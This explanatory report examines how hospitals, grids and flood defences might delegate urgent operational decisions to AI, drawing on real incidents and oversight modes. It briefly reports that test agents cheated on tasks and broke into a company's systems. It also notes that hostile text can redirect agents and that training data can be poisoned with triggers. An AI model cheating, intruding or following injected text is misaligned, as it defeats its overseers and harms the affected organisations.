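# Delegating operational and security decisions to AI in critical public institutions

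## What is handed over, and to what kind of system

Hospitals, utilities, flood-defence agencies, schools and government departments face decisions that must be made quickly, such as whether to cut a computer off from the network, lock a door, disconnect part of the electrical load or close a valve. Delegating such a decision to AI means giving a software system the authority to take the action itself, with or without a person's approval. Institutions consider this because software can act in seconds, but they hesitate because a wrong action can take effect just as fast while patients or pupils are in the building.

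The University of New Mexico's hospitals faced a decision of this sort on Monday 26 October 2026. Administrators told staff that the network breach had come to light at around 11:30 a.m. Some 40 minutes later they asked staff to shut down and unplug computers and turn off the Wi-Fi on mobile devices (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack*, 2026). Ambulances went to other hospitals for about two hours, according to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). During that time the state had no emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries, and more than 30 clinics cancelled their appointments (Associated Press, *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients*, 2026). All facilities were working again by Wednesday, and the university paid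 no ransom, according to *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026).

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through other software or equipment. If the hospital had given an agent the authority to disconnect machines, it could have started isolating computers at 11:30, before the duty manager had picked up the phone. People may take longer to respond at night. The head of the University of Mississippi Medical Center learned of an attack there in February 2026 from a text very early in the morning (UMMC, 2026). The centre then shut down its network, and its staff switched to binders and paper charts.

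Disconnecting systems also does harm. PwC (2021) found that when Ireland's health service switched off all its IT systems in May 2021 to contain an attack, this cut off the attackers but also immediately left clinicians without access to the systems, including patient information. An agent that did the same on a false alarm would disrupt clinicians' work without stopping any attack. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell how much disconnection was necessary. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that officials in New Mexico said the attack had reached only end-user devices and no core servers, while the attackers claimed to have hit 36,000 systems. If the officials are right, a narrower disconnection might have been enough, but disconnecting may also be why the attack didn't reach the servers.

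So the institution gains speed and gives up some or all of the check on whether the alarm is real. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how the time available compares with the time required. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until action can no longer prevent the harm. The time required is how long a person or machine takes to detect, diagnose, decide and act. In New Mexico, people took at least 40 minutes from detection to issuing an instruction. The time available there is unknown because the hospital, citing the criminal investigation, has disclosed little about what the intruders did.

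### Which decisions are meant

The decisions at issue here are operational and security decisions. Five verbs cover most of them:

- isolate a computer, or a whole section of a network;
- lock a door or a user account;
- shed electrical load, which means disconnecting some customers or equipment on purpose so that the rest keep their supply;
- shut a valve, a flood gate or a ventilation system;
- reroute water, power, data or ambulances.

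Many of these actions pass through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers, doors and ventilation. Such actions affect everyone who depends on the equipment and take effect before anyone can object.

Administrative decisions about individuals, such as those on benefit claims, work permits or tax audits, are a separate subject from operational and security decisions because the remedies and the evidence are different. A bad refusal may do severe harm, but the official who refuses a claim can give reasons to a named person, who can usually appeal. A water utility can learn very little from an agent's good record in renewing passports about whether to let an agent close a valve. The distinction also matters when reading government announcements, because most public-sector "agentic AI" so far is administrative.

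### Three kinds of system

People use the word "AI" for equipment that works, and fails, in quite different ways.

The simplest automatic systems follow fixed rules and do not use AI. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value. An interlock blocks an action while some condition holds, for instance by keeping a machine from starting while its guard is open. Hospital back-up power works in the same way. Emergency generators at Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) start automatically, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). A rule goes wrong when its designer did not foresee the situation, when someone sets the threshold badly, or when a sensor gives a false reading. The same conditions then produce the same error every time, so an engineer can reproduce the fault and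 correct it.

Engineers train a predictive or control model on records of past operation rather than writing a rule for each case. The model then produces a forecast, a classification or a control setting for new conditions. Utilities, for example, use such models in drones that inspect transmission towers and pipelines to find faults early. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, list misread anomalies among the main weaknesses of these systems. They argue that trained systems cope well with the kinds of variation in their data but badly with real novelty. When a system has no adequate rule for the conditions it meets, it may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. This is a problem for emergency use, because severe emergencies are rare and there are few records of them. An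 attacker can also tamper with the training data so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears.

AI agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, receive a goal in ordinary words, work out the steps and issue commands to other software, adjusting as the results come back. The Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) reports that the UAE government has a technical support agent of this kind, which manages IT services and helps technical teams resolve faults. Because nobody lists an agent's possible actions in advance, it can carry out a plan in which each command looks reasonable but the commands together do damage. Hostile text in a file or message can also redirect it. Unlike a relay, which cannot look for another way to its goal, an agent can reach its goal by a route its owner never intended. In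 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cheated on their tasks and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khaleej Times's *As AI agent use grows in the UAE, cybersecurity experts explain* (2026) presents the case as a warning for governments now adopting agents.

The three also differ in what an engineer can find out after a failure. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that many operators already fail to monitor their operational technology, and that adding AI will make it even harder to establish why a process failed. His company sells the monitoring he recommends, but his point does not depend on that, because an operator who cannot tell a malfunction from an attack does not know what to repair before restarting.

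One installation may well contain all three kinds of system. An agent might read a trained model's demand forecast and order a breaker closed, while a relay next to the breaker still opens it if the current runs too high. The relay is then an independent safety function, a simple non-AI device or program that brings equipment to a safe state whatever the AI does. Operating limits are a wider category. They are bounds on what the AI may do, enforced by something other than the AI. For example, a cap on how many computers an agent may isolate in an hour is an operating limit if the network equipment applies the cap and the agent cannot change it. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and cyber agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries have issued joint guidance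 on AI in operational technology.

Engineers can often agree on a safe state for a breaker, a pump or a door, though even a door may need to be locked against an intruder and open in a fire. It is harder to agree on one for a hospital network, because switching the network off protects it from an intruder but puts patients at risk. No simple device can therefore be trusted to shut it down in every case.

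### Four modes of oversight

Once an institution knows what kind of system it has, it must decide what people do while the system runs. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes and assign tasks to each.

| Mode | What people do | Tasks assigned to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode (human out of the loop) | Nobody approves or watches each action; the system acts within preset limits | Routine running of infrastructure; instant physical stabilisation, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds | People are physically too slow, so safety has to come from the design and its safeguards |
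| Veto mode (human on the loop) | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it | Predictive maintenance and steady-state operation | The system is stable but may misread a physical anomaly |
| Approval mode (human in the loop) | The system cannot act until a person approves the action | Restoring service after a failure; reconfiguring a network | A mistake may cause major physical, social or environmental harm |
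| Human in command | People set the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the system works | Crisis management, disaster recovery, large-scale failures, cyber-warfare | The trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability |

For Sharma and Pursiainen, the crucial difference is between veto and approval. In veto mode a person may override the system, while in approval mode the system needs that person's consent to act. An institution's choice between the two determines what happens by default when nobody answers. If the duty manager misses the call in approval mode, the computers stay connected and the attacker carries on, whereas in veto mode the system disconnects them even if the alarm was false.

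Human in command operates above the other modes and can be combined with any of them. A hospital board might decide that an agent may isolate office laptops by itself, must ask before touching the intensive-care network, and must hand over to the crisis team once it has isolated a certain number of machines. The laptops would then be in automatic mode and intensive care in approval mode, with the board in command of both. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary and expect systems to switch between them, or run several at once, depending on the function.

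For water and digital infrastructure, they recommend veto mode for routine inspection and approval mode where an intervention affects safety or continuity of service. For health and hospital logistics, they recommend approval mode by default because errors can be fatal. The health entry covers delivery robots, monitoring systems, perimeter security and surgical robots, so it applies more directly to a hospital's physical security than to its network security.

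The scheme is useful for sorting tasks, but it gives least help with decisions that are both urgent and high-consequence, where an institution needs it most. Sharma and Pursiainen write that automatic operation may suit tasks that are either low-risk or time-critical, and they reserve approval for decisions with high consequences. Isolating a hospital's computers during an attack is time-critical and has high consequences, so it fits both modes. They also require that design and safeguards assure safety in automatic mode, which is hard to achieve in the novel crises where they expect trained systems to fail. Their paper is conceptual, drawing the assignments from standards, law and crisis research without testing them on operators or equipment.

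They also write that in a crisis, stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human decisions, and that a constant stream of AI alerts can add to the overload. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The catch rate is the share of wrong machine actions that a human reviewer stops in time. There is good evidence that supervisors miss errors, and where the catch rate is low, approval mode takes time and adds little protection.

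### How far public bodies have gone by late 2026

The UAE has made the boldest public commitment. In April 2026 its government announced a framework to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to convert services early. Its statement does not specify which half will move, or what share of the decisions in a converted service an agent would make, though press reports have described the plan as half of the public sector "run by agents", as Khaleej Times put it.

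The systems launched since then are more modest. In May the government introduced its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to the Government of Dubai, the first three mainly help staff work faster. The technical support agent comes closest to making operational decisions, but it is unclear from the government's account whether it may, for example, disconnect a server without human approval. At the same event the state oil company ADNOC reported having more than 115 agents in corporate functions such as human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. It also announced ENERGYai, a platform to connect agents across the energy business, but gave no detail on what those agents may do to plant equipment.

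According to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, by August officials were holding workshops on data and infrastructure and planning a self-assessment, with technical and operational criteria, to help determine which systems count as agentic. A loose reading of those criteria would bring the UAE closer to its 50% target without any agent gaining new authority.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared technical platform, FedAI. The state news agency WAM reported in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) that the target is now a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures. This is a weaker promise than April's, because officials could still make every decision in an operation that agents support, though the change may only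 reflect drafting or translation. Mira, the assistant through which the public will deal with government, is due in March 2027. It will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, as The National reported in *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The first 17 partners joined FedAI only in the week of the Cabinet's approval, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). None of these announcements describes an agent that sheds load, locks doors or shuts down a network in an emergency.

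Energy sites may be further along, but the evidence is thinner. Lee, writing for Dragos in early 2026, reports "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of agents making decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He describes AI moving from support work such as weather forecasting into the control loop, the cycle of measurement and command that controls physical equipment. He names no site and gives no numbers, so his account is evidence that such deployments exist, but little evidence of how many there are or how well they work. He also reports that pressure from chief executives, boards and investors is reducing the time for testing, and he urges operators to ask how they would run the plant if the AI vanished overnight. They would need a fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI fails or someone switches it off.

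HelpAG, a cybersecurity company affiliated with the telecoms group Etisalat, has put more than 20 agents into its security operations centre within six months. Its chief executive told Khaleej Times that other agents supervise them and that a human is ultimately accountable. The system is already in use, though at a private company. A human can be ultimately accountable in any of the four modes, including the one in which that person first learns of an action after the computers have shut down.

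## How much time a decision allows

An institution can choose sensibly among the four modes of oversight only after measuring how long the decision can wait. Approval mode is useless if no person could decide in time, however good their judgment. If there are hours to spare, speed is a weak reason to let an AI act alone.

### The margin, and when a veto is real

Subtracting the four parts of the time required from the time available gives the margin:

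margin = time available − (detect + diagnose + decide + act)

With a negative margin, even the right action comes too late.

In a hypothetical hospital, security staff estimate that an intruder who sets off a first alarm at 2 a.m. will reach the patient-record servers 30 minutes later. The night operator needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm and another 12 to confirm an attack. Reaching the duty manager and getting a decision takes 8 minutes, and disconnecting the servers takes 10. The total is 35 minutes, so the servers are disconnected 5 minutes too late. Software that completes all these steps in one minute would finish with 29 minutes to spare.

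The hospital's third option is to automate everything except the decision. The software detects and diagnoses the problem in a minute, the manager takes her 8 minutes to decide, and the software disconnects the servers at once, leaving a margin of 21 minutes in approval mode. If the manager doesn't trust the software's diagnosis and has the operator repeat it, which takes 12 minutes, 9 minutes still remain. Timing the four parts separately shows that this hospital was slow at detecting, diagnosing and disconnecting the servers, and that it can speed up all three while leaving the decision to the manager.

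Averages can hide the cases in which staff respond too late. Suppose the intruder may take between 20 and 60 minutes and the staff between 15 and 45. At the midpoints of 40 and 30, the staff finish with 10 minutes to spare. But if the intruder takes 20 minutes and the staff take 45, the staff finish 25 minutes too late.

In veto mode, the machine's own action sets a second deadline. The supervisor has a real veto only if they can notice the action, work out that it is wrong, decide to stop it and reverse it before it becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent closes the cooling-water valve to a server room because of a false leak alarm. If the servers overheat after 15 minutes and a technician needs 10 to find the mistake and reopen the valve, the technician has a veto. If the agent cuts the power to the servers instead, they immediately lose whatever data they were writing, and the technician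 can only start the repair.

An institution can give people more time to veto a machine's action by making the machine announce the action and wait before taking it. A 10-minute wait for objections is easy to fit in when 30 minutes are available and the machine needs only one minute. But if only 20 seconds are available, waiting long enough for a person to think uses up the time the machine was meant to save.

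### How nuclear regulation tests a manual action

Nuclear regulators have long faced the reverse question of when a plant may rely on a person to do something that automatic equipment could do. Engineers call this crediting a manual action, and to get the credit, a plant's owner has to show that the crew will finish in time.

In November 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published draft guidance on comparing the time available for operator action with the time required. The guidance was for analyses of whether a plant has sufficiently different backups if its digital controls fail. For an earlier draft on digital controls, the industry had recommended that the action follow a written emergency procedure and that a best-estimate analysis show that the expected time is shorter than the time available. It had also recommended that the owner then commit to checking the analysis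 on a simulator of the plant.

For fires, the NRC asks for manual actions that are feasible and reliable, which roughly means that crews can complete them in time and do so dependably. The evidence includes "time-authenticated demonstrations", in which people carry out the action as far as possible while being timed. They must finish before the fire causes the consequence that the action is meant to prevent.

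A timed drill leaves out smoke, other alarms and staff absences, so its result needs an added margin. ANS-58.8, the American standard for operator response times, has designers start with empirically based response times and add a safety margin, according to its GlobalSpec catalogue entry. One stated aim is to avoid overburdening operators. The size of the margin is harder to settle. Some comments on the 2009 draft asked for more help with uncertainty in both times. An industry commenter pointed out that fire analyses already rest on cautious assumptions about the fire. The NRC nevertheless held that owners should address the uncertainties for every action, because the fire rule does not rank actions by their importance to risk.

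The NRC also reviews plant changes that could affect safety and that alter what staff do, when they do it or how much they have to do. Its example is replacing an automatic action with a manual one. Automating a manual action can also qualify, because the operator's job changes from closing a valve, for example, to watching software close it.

A hospital or water utility could use most of this approach. It would run the drill with the night shift, time each of the four parts, and plan around the slow results. Estimating the time available would be harder. A nuclear engineer can calculate from physics how long a pump will run without cooling, but an intruder chooses how fast to move, so the estimate for a network is less reliable.

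### Texas, February 2021

Two electricity emergencies show how the method applies to real time limits. In Texas, people had just enough time to act. A power grid holds a steady frequency, 60 hertz (Hz) in the United States, only while generation matches demand. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and if it stays low for long, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage.

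During the winter storm of February 2021, generators failed across Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint study by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts (MW) was out of service for more than two days. That was nearly half the state's record winter demand for 2021. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, began ordering blackouts early on 15 February. Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather* puts the grid's lowest frequency at 59.3 Hz. The operators had minutes to disconnect enough customers to stabilize the grid. At the peak they had cut off 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* describes it as the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history.

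People could do this in minutes because most of the work had been done in advance. Every control room displays the frequency, so operators see a drop immediately. Diagnosis is also quick, since a falling frequency means too little generation, whatever the cause. The remedy was already known, so the operators only had to decide how much load to cut and then pass on the order.

The Texas operators also had relays as a backstop, set to disconnect customers automatically if the frequency fell too far. Most proposals for AI in emergencies reverse this order, with the machine acting first and a person expected to catch its mistakes. Letting people act first with an automatic backstop is possible wherever the time margin is positive but thin. It gives people the chance to choose, and the system need not collapse if they fail to act in time.

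Once the frequency had recovered, decisions such as whose power to restore first could be made over hours or days. ERCOT's request to shed load stayed in force for 70.5 hours, by Coleman's figures.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The problem was high voltage, and the blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators, and experts from two countries the blackout did not affect led its inquiry.

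Generators, lines and customers' equipment exchange reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but sustains electric and magnetic fields. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Power stations can absorb it as well. When the voltage gets too high for a power station's own protection, the station disconnects and no longer absorbs reactive power. The voltage then rises further, and the next station disconnects.

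The clock times below come from the panel's findings and from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica.

| Time | Event | Time left before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Night before | A power station due to help control voltage drops out; Red Eléctrica picks no substitute | Many hours |
| 10:30 | First significant swings in voltage | 2 hours |
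| 12:03 | First large oscillation; the control room begins its standard countermeasures | 30 minutes |
| 12:19 | Second large oscillation; more countermeasures | 14 minutes |
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise; operators begin reconnecting shunt reactors | 11 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins its final climb | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | 8 seconds |
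| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces | 7 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses | 0 |

From 12:32:57, nobody could have done anything useful by hand. In the third group of disconnections, Red Eléctrica recorded gaps as short as 27 milliseconds between one plant and the next.

In the 84 seconds before the collapse, Spain had shunt reactors available that operators could not connect in time. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. The panel found that operators had to switch the rest manually, and each operation took time. Some of those reactors had been in service shortly before, but the control room had disconnected them when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel recommended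 automatic control of shunt reactors. A fixed rule that responds to measured voltage can do this without AI.

At 12:22 the operators still had 11 minutes. They reconnected reactors and asked for more gas-fired stations to help hold the voltage, but the quickest one on offer needed an hour and a half. They had detected and diagnosed the problem and decided what to do, but they ran out of time to carry it out. Software that reached the same decision in a second would have saved only a few minutes, far less than the station needed.

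The need for Portugal's consent also caused delay. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the Portuguese operator agreed to reduce the flow between the countries from 12:45 at the earliest, while Red Eléctrica says an adjustment began at 12:27. A faster reduction would have helped against the oscillations but would also have raised the voltage.

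The best chance for a person to intervene came the night before the cascade. Red Eléctrica had scheduled seven gas-fired and three nuclear stations for voltage control, Argus Media reports, and chose not to replace one that dropped out. Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, said that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2025). The panel's simulations give her some support, since they showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But a replacement station would have helped only if it had absorbed enough reactive power, and the panel found that several large conventional stations had absorbed less than the rules required.

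How much time the operators had depends on what counts as the first detectable sign, and the companies involved have reasons to disagree. Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon nothing could have "remotely predicted" what followed. Aelec, the power companies' association, replies that Red Eléctrica was running with the year's lowest level of synchronous (conventional) generation and had ignored repeated earlier warnings about voltage, as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports. The operators had half an hour by Red Eléctrica's account and much longer by Aelec's.

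Red Eléctrica's own review complicates its position. Its engineers found that small disturbances of the same type as the 12:03 oscillation had been present since 10:30. They were detectable, but nobody had recognized them as a warning. Better monitoring would have added up to an hour and a half to the time available, about as long as the gas station needed to start. This would not have required delegating authority to a machine, and people on both sides of the argument about autonomy could accept this use of software. The panel recommended more high-resolution monitoring.

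### Four time bands

Decisions can be sorted by the order of magnitude of the time available.

| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | A relay disconnects a faulty power line | Set the rule beforehand and study the record afterwards |
| Seconds | Connecting shunt reactors in the last half-minute before the Iberian collapse; stopping lifts on an earthquake warning | At most press a stop button already within reach, without time to diagnose |
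| Minutes | Shedding load in Texas | Approve, refuse or choose the size of a prepared action, if someone on duty has the facts to hand |
| Hours | Replacing the missing Spanish power station the night before | Investigate, consult the people affected and look for alternatives |

The shortest time a decision could credibly allow should determine its band. An attack on a hospital network, for example, may allow minutes or hours, depending on how fast the intruder moves. The bands are also a poor guide to whether a particular shift can respond in time, because ten minutes is not enough if the only qualified person is asleep at home. The institution still has to time its own staff, and it can compare the results with experiments on how fast people take over from automation.

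An emergency can also pass from one band to the next, as the Iberian one did in under a day. By the time it reached the seconds band, only automatic equipment could respond. An institution planning to delegate a decision that must be made in seconds should therefore look for an earlier decision, with hours to make it, that would make the later one unnecessary. Sometimes there isn't one, because some faults, such as short circuits, happen without warning.

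### Deciding the rule in advance

Institutions usually pre-authorise decisions in the two fastest bands. People set the rule in calm conditions, when they can take weeks to test it and consult lawyers and the customers who would lose power. The machine then only executes the rule.

When Europe's grid split into two parts in January 2021, automatic systems responded within seconds. They drew on power reserves and support from neighbouring grids, and cut off some industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance by contract. Together these measures stabilised the frequency, ENTSO-E (2021) found. Operators then brought both halves back to 50 Hz by hand over the following minutes.

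A usable rule needs a trigger, an action, a limit and a point at which people take over. A hospital might decide that if the same malicious program appears on three office computers within ten minutes, the system isolates those computers and any others that show it, up to 50, and then calls the duty manager. Giving an AI agent the goal of containing an attack is a looser kind of pre-authorisation, because people approve a purpose and some limits but the agent chooses the action in the moment. The hospital's board can defend the first approach by defending the rule, but to defend using the agent it would also have to show that the agent chooses well.

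Pre-authorisation gives up the chance to notice that a rule does not fit the situation. On 28 April, the automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, and the panel confirmed that it met the requirements. It was designed for a shortage of generation, in which cutting demand restores the balance, and it would have passed a drill for that emergency. But cutting demand also raises the voltage, and high voltage was already causing the system to collapse. Red Eléctrica concluded that the load shedding spread the voltage problem into northern Spain. By then the grid probably could not have been saved, so the load shedding was more a failed remedy than a cause.

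Keeping a person in the loop does not necessarily solve this. The countermeasures against the oscillations were also written in advance, and control-room staff applied them over several minutes. The measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) concludes that operators should recheck established procedures for side effects as the grid changes. Red Eléctrica says the measures were necessary because damping takes priority and the voltage was still within limits. Either way, people following a procedure under pressure may see no reason to question it, even when they have time.

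In Texas, ERCOT did not anticipate that its blackouts would cut power to facilities that produce and process natural gas, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by Minnesota's municipal utilities. Gas-fired power stations needed that gas. Nobody knows how much generation was lost this way, because nobody had identified many of the gas facilities as critical customers, and better control-room software would have relied on the same incomplete list of those customers.

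Engineers can add conditions to a rule after each failure, and the panel wants defence plans to cover fast changes in voltage. These measures prepare the grid for another event like the first. An AI agent might in principle handle a new kind of event better by responding to conditions as they occur, which is the strongest argument for using one instead of a fixed rule. But Sharma and Pursiainen expect trained systems to do badly in truly new situations, and no person could correct the agent when decisions must be made within seconds.

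Rules that limit how far damage can spread depend less on foresight. When the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, protective equipment disconnected the alternating-current lines to France without diagnosing the voltage problem. Apart from a small area of south-western France that was briefly affected, the rest of the continent's grid was undisturbed, and Spain could use French power to restart its grid.

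## Comparing machine errors with human errors: the Dutch storm surge barrier

An institution may delegate a decision to a machine for reliability as well as speed. A computer decides when to close the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam. A storm surge gives hours of warning, so people would have time to decide, but the Dutch government chose a computer because it expected people to make more mistakes. The computer follows fixed rules and uses no AI. The case is still useful because engineers have spent more than 20 years checking whether the barrier is as reliable as its designers promised.

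### How the barrier closes

The barrier stands in the New Waterway, the 360-metre-wide shipping canal between Rotterdam's port and the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass. Closing them costs millions of euros in lost shipping, according to CGI, the company that built the decision system. Leaving them open in a severe storm could flood a region where the barrier protects about 2 million people (Waasdorp, 2025, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, master's thesis, Delft University of Technology).

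One system decides and others carry out the decision. BOS, the decision system, orders each phase of a closure. BESW, the main control system, then runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and instructs a third system, BESL, which drives the machines that push the gates out. A closure goes as follows:

1. BOS collects readings from weather stations and buoys. Every 10 minutes it calculates the water levels to expect near Rotterdam and Dordrecht.
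2. If the forecast exceeds 3.0 metres above the Dutch datum (roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, BOS starts the closing procedure.
3. BOS chooses the moment. When the Rhine's flow is normal, the gates close once the sea reaches 2 metres above the datum. When the river carries more than 6,000 cubic metres per second, BOS times the closure for slack water, the brief pause as the tidal current turns, which leaves more room behind the barrier for river water.
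4. BESW floods the docks and opens their doors, and the machines push the gates into the canal.
5. BESW lets water into the gates until they sink onto a sill on the canal bed.

The whole process takes two and a half hours on average, according to Mooyaart's (2025) Delft doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*.

Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that owns the barrier, keeps an operational team on hand whenever it expects flooding. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, the team monitors the automatic process and intervenes manually if necessary. This is veto mode, and the team has hours to use its veto. Operators can also send commands to BESW through their own interface, so they can close the barrier if BOS fails.

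The Maeslant barrier's gates closed just after 22:00 on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. For the first time, all six of the country's major storm surge barriers closed on the same day. *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* (MacErlean, 2024) describes the Maeslant closure as the barrier's first in a storm since its completion in 1997. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first closure to 2007, without describing the weather. Either way, one success is weak evidence of reliability, since a barrier that failed one time in ten would still have had a 90% chance of closing that night. MacErlean does not mention whether the team had to step in, so the closure shows that the machine and crew succeeded together, but not whether the machine would have succeeded alone.

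### The builder's figure for human error

CGI writes that it is "scientifically proven" that a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions, but cites no study. The same number appears in THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates used by nuclear engineers. Waasdorp takes error rates for the barrier's operators from this handbook. In THERP, 1 in 1,000 is the rate for a highly trained operator detecting a simple signal, while an untrained operator attempting a complex diagnosis fails 6 times in 10. The handbook may not be CGI's source, but its figures show that no single failure rate holds for every human decision.

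Deciding to close a barrier is harder than noticing a signal, so 1 in 1,000 may understate how often a human decision-maker would err. But the rate is for one person doing one task, and a team with several hours and a new forecast every 10 minutes has many chances to correct a mistake.

CGI's figure for the machine needs the same care, because it is a requirement and not a measurement. The government required that BOS wrongly leave the barrier open no more than once in 100,000 decisions, which would make it 100 times as reliable as the human in CGI's comparison. CGI says that proving this by tests would have taken at least 2,000 years. The company relied instead on more than 2,500 pages of design requirements, code inspections, automated tests and a pair of fault-tolerant computers. It claims that the finished system is more than 99.995% reliable per operation. This only puts the failure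 rate below 1 in 20,000, a limit five times as high as the government's, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

The gates can fail to move even after a correct decision to close them, so engineers estimate the probability of non-closure, which is the chance that the barrier fails to close when requested. The original limit was 1 in 1,000. A person who wrongly left the barrier open once in 1,000 storms would have reached that limit even if the equipment never failed. Mooyaart reports that the contractor chose a completely automatic procedure in 1989 to avoid failures due to human error.

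Soon after the barrier opened, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat doubted that it met the limit. In 2003 the nuclear consultancy NRG estimated that the barrier would fail about once in every 10 requests, 100 times as often as the limit allowed. The estimate rose even though nothing had broken. The designers had made a single estimate for all the software. NRG estimated the failure probability of each software task, and its lowest figure for one task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The designers had also assumed that a first-rate safety organisation would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

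Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but could not reduce its chance of failing to close to 1 in 1,000. It found that with a weaker limit of 1 in 100, it would need to raise only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. It adopted that limit, which is now the legal requirement. Mooyaart reports that barrier managers still have difficulty meeting it, and calculates that failures to close account for more than 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency.

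Suppose everything except the decision fails once in 100 requests. With a person who errs once in 1,000 making the decision, the barrier fails about 11 times in 1,000 requests. With a computer that errs once in 100,000, it fails about 10 times, so the computer prevents roughly one failure in eleven. If everything else fails once in 10 requests, as NRG estimated, the computer prevents only about one in a hundred. Automating the decision made sense for a barrier that met the original limit, but better maintenance and repair could have prevented far more failures in the barrier the Dutch actually had.

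### What formal verification can establish

Formal verification can nevertheless check the barrier's software more thoroughly than testing can. Engineers describe the program's behaviour mathematically and have a computer check whether a stated property holds in every situation the description allows. A typical property is that the control system treats a dock door as open if and only if at least two of its switches indicate that it is.

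In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) did this for the system that executes a closure. They translated a design document containing 15,000 lines of low-level code into a model with about 500 trillion possible states and checked 40 properties. Of these, 36 held immediately. Most of the others held after the team refined the model or reworded the requirement, and one was fundamentally incorrect. The work also exposed a flaw in the design document, which Rijkswaterstaat treats as authoritative. When some pumps malfunction, the control system could switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allows.

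To make the checks manageable, the team used a representative set of water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. They also checked only the design, and code can depart from a design. Beers and colleagues recount that other researchers had earlier verified the specification of BOS. A later team compared part of the finished code with that specification and found discrepancies. A proof about software also cannot establish that a motor will start or that a weather forecast is right.

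### The people in the automatic system

Rijkswaterstaat took two main measures to meet the limit of 1 in 100. It planned maintenance according to risk, and it gave people a role again by writing procedures for staff to repair or work around hardware and software failures during a closure. It counted those repairs in the official estimate. Mooyaart used the barrier's 2005 reliability analysis to test a method for finding the most valuable improvements, and formal procedures for human repair were among the crucial ones.

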